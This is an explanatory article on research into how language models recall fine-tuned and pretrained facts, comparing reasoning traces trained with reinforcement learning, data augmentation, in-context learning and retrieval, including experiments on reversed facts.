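The researchers first fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on 7,140 documents about a simplified, 350-category version of the invented hierarchy. They then trained it on sample reasoning traces for a handful of questions. A language model had written these traces with the facts in its context, after being told to make them sound like someone thinking aloud.

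The instructions allowed the writer to recall a fact only while thinking about that fact's subject. While thinking about France, for example, it could recall that France's most famous landmark is the Eiffel Tower, but not that the Eiffel Tower is a landmark in France. This matches what a fine-tuned model can recall. If none of the facts it could recall led to the answer, the writer had to suggest candidates and check them one by one. The traces also included some mistakes, followed by corrections.

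The last stage was reinforcement learning on 974 questions. The model wrote a trace and an answer, and rewarding correct answers made the traces that led to them more likely.

The comparison included ordinary fine-tuning, augmentation and in-context learning. Models trained with the first two methods also received reinforcement learning, but had to answer without a reasoning trace. This control is needed because reinforcement learning can improve recall by itself. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) rewarded three models for correct answers to factual questions, with no reasoning allowed and no facts shared between training and test. Accuracy rose by about 27 percent on average relative to the original models. Llama-3.1-8B went from 30.2 to 46.4 percent on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries.

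Reinforcement learning also creates a risk of leakage. While reasoning about a training question, the model might write a conclusion that answers a test question. If its final answer earns a reward, training makes that conclusion more probable too. Chaudhry and colleagues therefore built a second hierarchy with different names and, for five of the seven basic categories, a different kind of property. The model learned the documents about both hierarchies, but the augmentation and reinforcement learning used only the first. A different opening phrase for each hierarchy kept the model from mentioning one while reasoning about the other.

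### Results by kind of question

On the first hierarchy, reasoning did better than ordinary fine-tuning, especially on questions that required several facts. On syllogisms, it did almost as well as having the documents in context. Reasoning did about as well on the second hierarchy as on the first, but augmentation's gains disappeared there.

The second result is good evidence that the model learned a way to use stored facts rather than a set of answers. It doesn't show that augmentation fails on new documents, because nobody generated inferences from the second set, which would probably have helped. The two hierarchies also had the same shape and document style, so transfer to something like legal contracts remains untested.

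A model can answer some reversals by reasoning through other facts, but strict reversals can't be answered this way. On strict reversals in the second hierarchy, reasoning did better than augmentation but still much worse than in-context learning.

### Guessing a name and checking it

Chaudhry and colleagues used the fictitious celebrities to examine strict reversals more closely. In the training data, 60 of the 120 names appeared only before their descriptions. The researchers used 30 of these to train the model to reason and the other 30 for testing. Ordinary fine-tuning failed even with 16 attempts at each question. The reasoning model answered some questions correctly, and more when given more attempts, but in-context learning was clearly better.

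In one successful trace, the model has to name the record-breaking free-diver who swam with the mythical Kraken. It starts with Cassidy Hammond, recalls that Hammond was an architect, and moves on. After rejecting 22 people in this way, it comes to Dominic Mullins, recalls a description that matches the question, and keeps the name. It then considers several more people, including another free-diver with no connection to the Kraken, before answering "Dominic Mullins".

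Every check in this trace goes from a name to a description, the order the model learned in training, so the model never reverses the fact. It can succeed only if it happens to propose the right name, because the description doesn't help it recall that name.

The model also has to recall each description correctly, and the same trace shows that this recall is unreliable. The model credits two different people with the same series of mystery novels, and two others with unearthing the same ancient city. Presumably at least one attribution in each pair is wrong. If the model had linked the Kraken to the wrong person, it would probably have stopped at that person.

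A simple calculation shows how much these errors cost. Suppose the model goes through $N$ names in random order, checks at most $m$, recognises the right one with probability $s$, and wrongly accepts any other with probability $\epsilon$. It then answers correctly with probability

$$P = \frac{s}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{m}(1-\epsilon)^{k-1}$$

With 120 names and $s = 0.9$, the results are as follows. The error rates are made up.

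| Most names checked | No false matches | 2 percent false matches |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 22.5% | 17% |
| 120 | 90% | 34% |

Longer reasoning traces help much less when the model makes occasional mistakes. Checking every name would also be impractical if there were thousands instead of 120.

More attempts raise the chance that at least one answer is right, but someone still has to identify the right one. Users normally get only one answer, and the score for a single attempt stayed low.

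Ordinary fine-tuning failed here even though the model had also practised producing random names from the full set. This control makes it unlikely that a preference for certain names was the main cause of the failure, but it may have missed some names. It used 120 examples, plus paraphrases, and if each example used one randomly drawn name, about 44 names would never have appeared.

The precautions against leakage were weaker here because the test names had no separate opening phrase. While reasoning about training questions, the model could have practised recalling the people in the test. Chaudhry and colleagues think this made little difference, since the single-attempt score was close to the score for strict reversals on the second hierarchy.

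Allen-Zhu and Li found that writing out intermediate steps did not help their models find a name from its attributes. The sample traces demonstrated guessing and checking, which may explain the difference. Reinforcement learning can then strengthen this habit, but it can only reward correct answers that the model writes. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang and colleagues counted how often each correct answer appeared in 128 samples before training. Among test questions that the model initially got wrong, training corrected about 52 percent of those whose answer had appeared 9 to 16 times, but only 6 to 13 percent of those whose answer had never appeared.

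### Reasoning about facts from pretraining

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found that reasoning helped even with questions that need only one fact, such as "Who was the tenth king of Nepal?" They used three models whose reasoning can be switched on and off, so the weights were the same in both conditions.

Part of the benefit of reasoning came from the extra computation. When Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning trace was replaced with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on one set of questions was 26.2 percent, up from 20.6 percent with no reasoning. On another set, accuracy rose from 45.7 to 55.4 percent. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so being in reasoning mode doesn't account for the whole gain. Very long filler made the results worse.

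The content of the trace mattered too. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from each trace, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning switched off. This worked considerably better than filler of similar length. In the Nepal example, the model failed when it answered directly but succeeded with the other kings in its context.

Traces that contain a false fact are less likely to lead to a right answer. On the first set of questions, 41.4 percent of traces with only correct facts led to a right answer, compared with 26.4 percent of traces containing an error. On the second, the figures were 71.1 and 32.2 percent. Harder questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, which explains some of the gap, but a difference remained between traces for the same question. Keeping only traces with correct facts would have raised accuracy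 from 27.9 to 31.3 percent on the first set. However, the researchers used a web search to identify those traces, and an operator who can search the web could often look up the answer directly.

In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B to recall facts better by rewarding correct answers to TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. They then tested the model on other question sets. The middle column shows results for the original model after fine-tuning on its own successful reasoning traces. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

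| Questions | Original | Fine-tuned on traces | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.1 | 63.8 | 70.0 |
| Natural Questions | 30.7 | 31.5 | 34.9 |
| HotpotQA | 25.5 | 26.0 | 27.6 |
| SimpleQA | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.1 |

The gains carried over to other questions but were much smaller. The traces became slightly longer, from 94 to 107 tokens on TriviaQA, but the reasoning did not visibly improve. When asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model reasoned its way to a wrong name, while the trained one immediately wrote "Rudyard Kipling". Ma and Hewitt did not test reinforcement learning without reasoning, and the results in *Beyond Reasoning* suggest that it could have produced some of the same gains.

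Reasoning also seems to help much more with reversals of familiar facts. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia. Without reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent of the facts it had stored when the question followed the order of the source text, and 74 percent when the question reversed it. Reasoning narrowed the gap from 9 points to 2. These are not strict reversals, because a model's pretraining data may state a Wikipedia fact in both orders or contain other facts that lead to the same answer.

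Calderon and colleagues also found that reversed multiple-choice questions were no harder than direct ones. They conclude that the models store the association in both directions and only fail to recall it. But a model could check each option in the forward direction, as Gemini did with the divers, so the result is weak evidence that it stores the reverse.

### Retrieving the original document

Another way to get a fact into the context is to keep the training documents and fetch the relevant one when a question arrives. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen and colleagues argue that this helps because training on one task often fails to store information in the weights in a form that another task can use, whereas the original document keeps all of it available. They take the term "latent learning" from experiments in which rats explored a maze while neither hungry nor thirsty. When the rats later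 became hungry, they went straight to food they had previously ignored.

One experiment used small transformers trained from scratch and 4,096 codebooks, each mapping 40 input symbols to output symbols. The training data included every codebook's full definition and many messages encoded with it, but for some codebooks, certain symbols never appeared in the encoded messages. The models could reproduce the definitions, and they could encode the missing symbols when the definition was in context, but they almost always failed when it wasn't. A model given the relevant document along with some irrelevant ones did very well.

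Retrieval had a similar effect on reversals. The training data contained 20,000 facts and the reverse of all but 200 of them. A model without retrieval scored near zero on the 200 missing reversals, despite training on the other 19,800, while a model with retrieval usually succeeded. Irrelevant documents did not help, and neither did training on larger batches.

The model needed both the right document and practice at using it. About an eighth of the reversal examples stated a fact and its reverse together, which gave the model practice at reversing facts in its context. Without these examples, accuracy with retrieval was only about 12 percent on the missing reversals. In a similar test with the codebooks, it was about 6 percent. A pretrained language model has already had plenty of such practice, so this is mainly a problem for models trained from scratch.

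Retrieval also helped in a maze task modelled on the rat experiments, where the model had to find objects it had passed but never been given as a goal. Performance was still far from perfect, perhaps because the model had to turn an old route into a long series of new moves.

These experiments used an *oracle*, which always supplied a relevant document, whereas a real search can miss it. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) used an ordinary search system for questions about events in 2024, which the models had not seen in pretraining. With four options per question, Mistral-7B scored 27.6 percent without help, 32.0 percent after further training on the articles and 65.4 percent with retrieved passages.

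Fine-tuning on questions and answers scored higher still, at 81.3 percent. But two language models wrote the training and test questions from the same short passages, so the training questions may well have covered many of the tested facts. Each question also came from a single passage of about 200 tokens, which made retrieval easier than if the facts had been in separate documents.

### Which route suits which question

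Reasoning over stored facts suits questions that are hard to predict but that the model can answer through a series of forward recalls, such as the one about Barrington's prize. The developer needs some questions with checkable answers to train the model, and every reply takes longer. If users keep asking the same few questions, augmentation is probably better because the model can then answer immediately.

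For a strict reversal, retrieval is much safer. A search for "A Journey Through Time" finds the sentence about its director whichever name comes first, and the user can check the source. But the operator has to store the documents, and a search works poorly when the question doesn't resemble the text that answers it. The question about the prize for Barrington's film doesn't include the title, so a single search might find the document about her and miss the one about the Silver Lantern.

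The model could solve this by recalling the title and then searching for it. There is some evidence that stored and retrieved facts work well together. In *From Storage to Access*, Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B up to ten retrieved facts, after removing any that contained the answer, and trained it with reinforcement learning to write the missing links. A frozen copy of the original model then answered using both the retrieved facts and the written links. Average accuracy on three sets of multi-hop questions rose from 24.4 to 31.3 percent, and further training to reason and answer directly raised it to 33.1 percent. When the model has only just learned the facts, the operator should check the recalled links against the documents, because one wrong title would make the model search for the wrong film.
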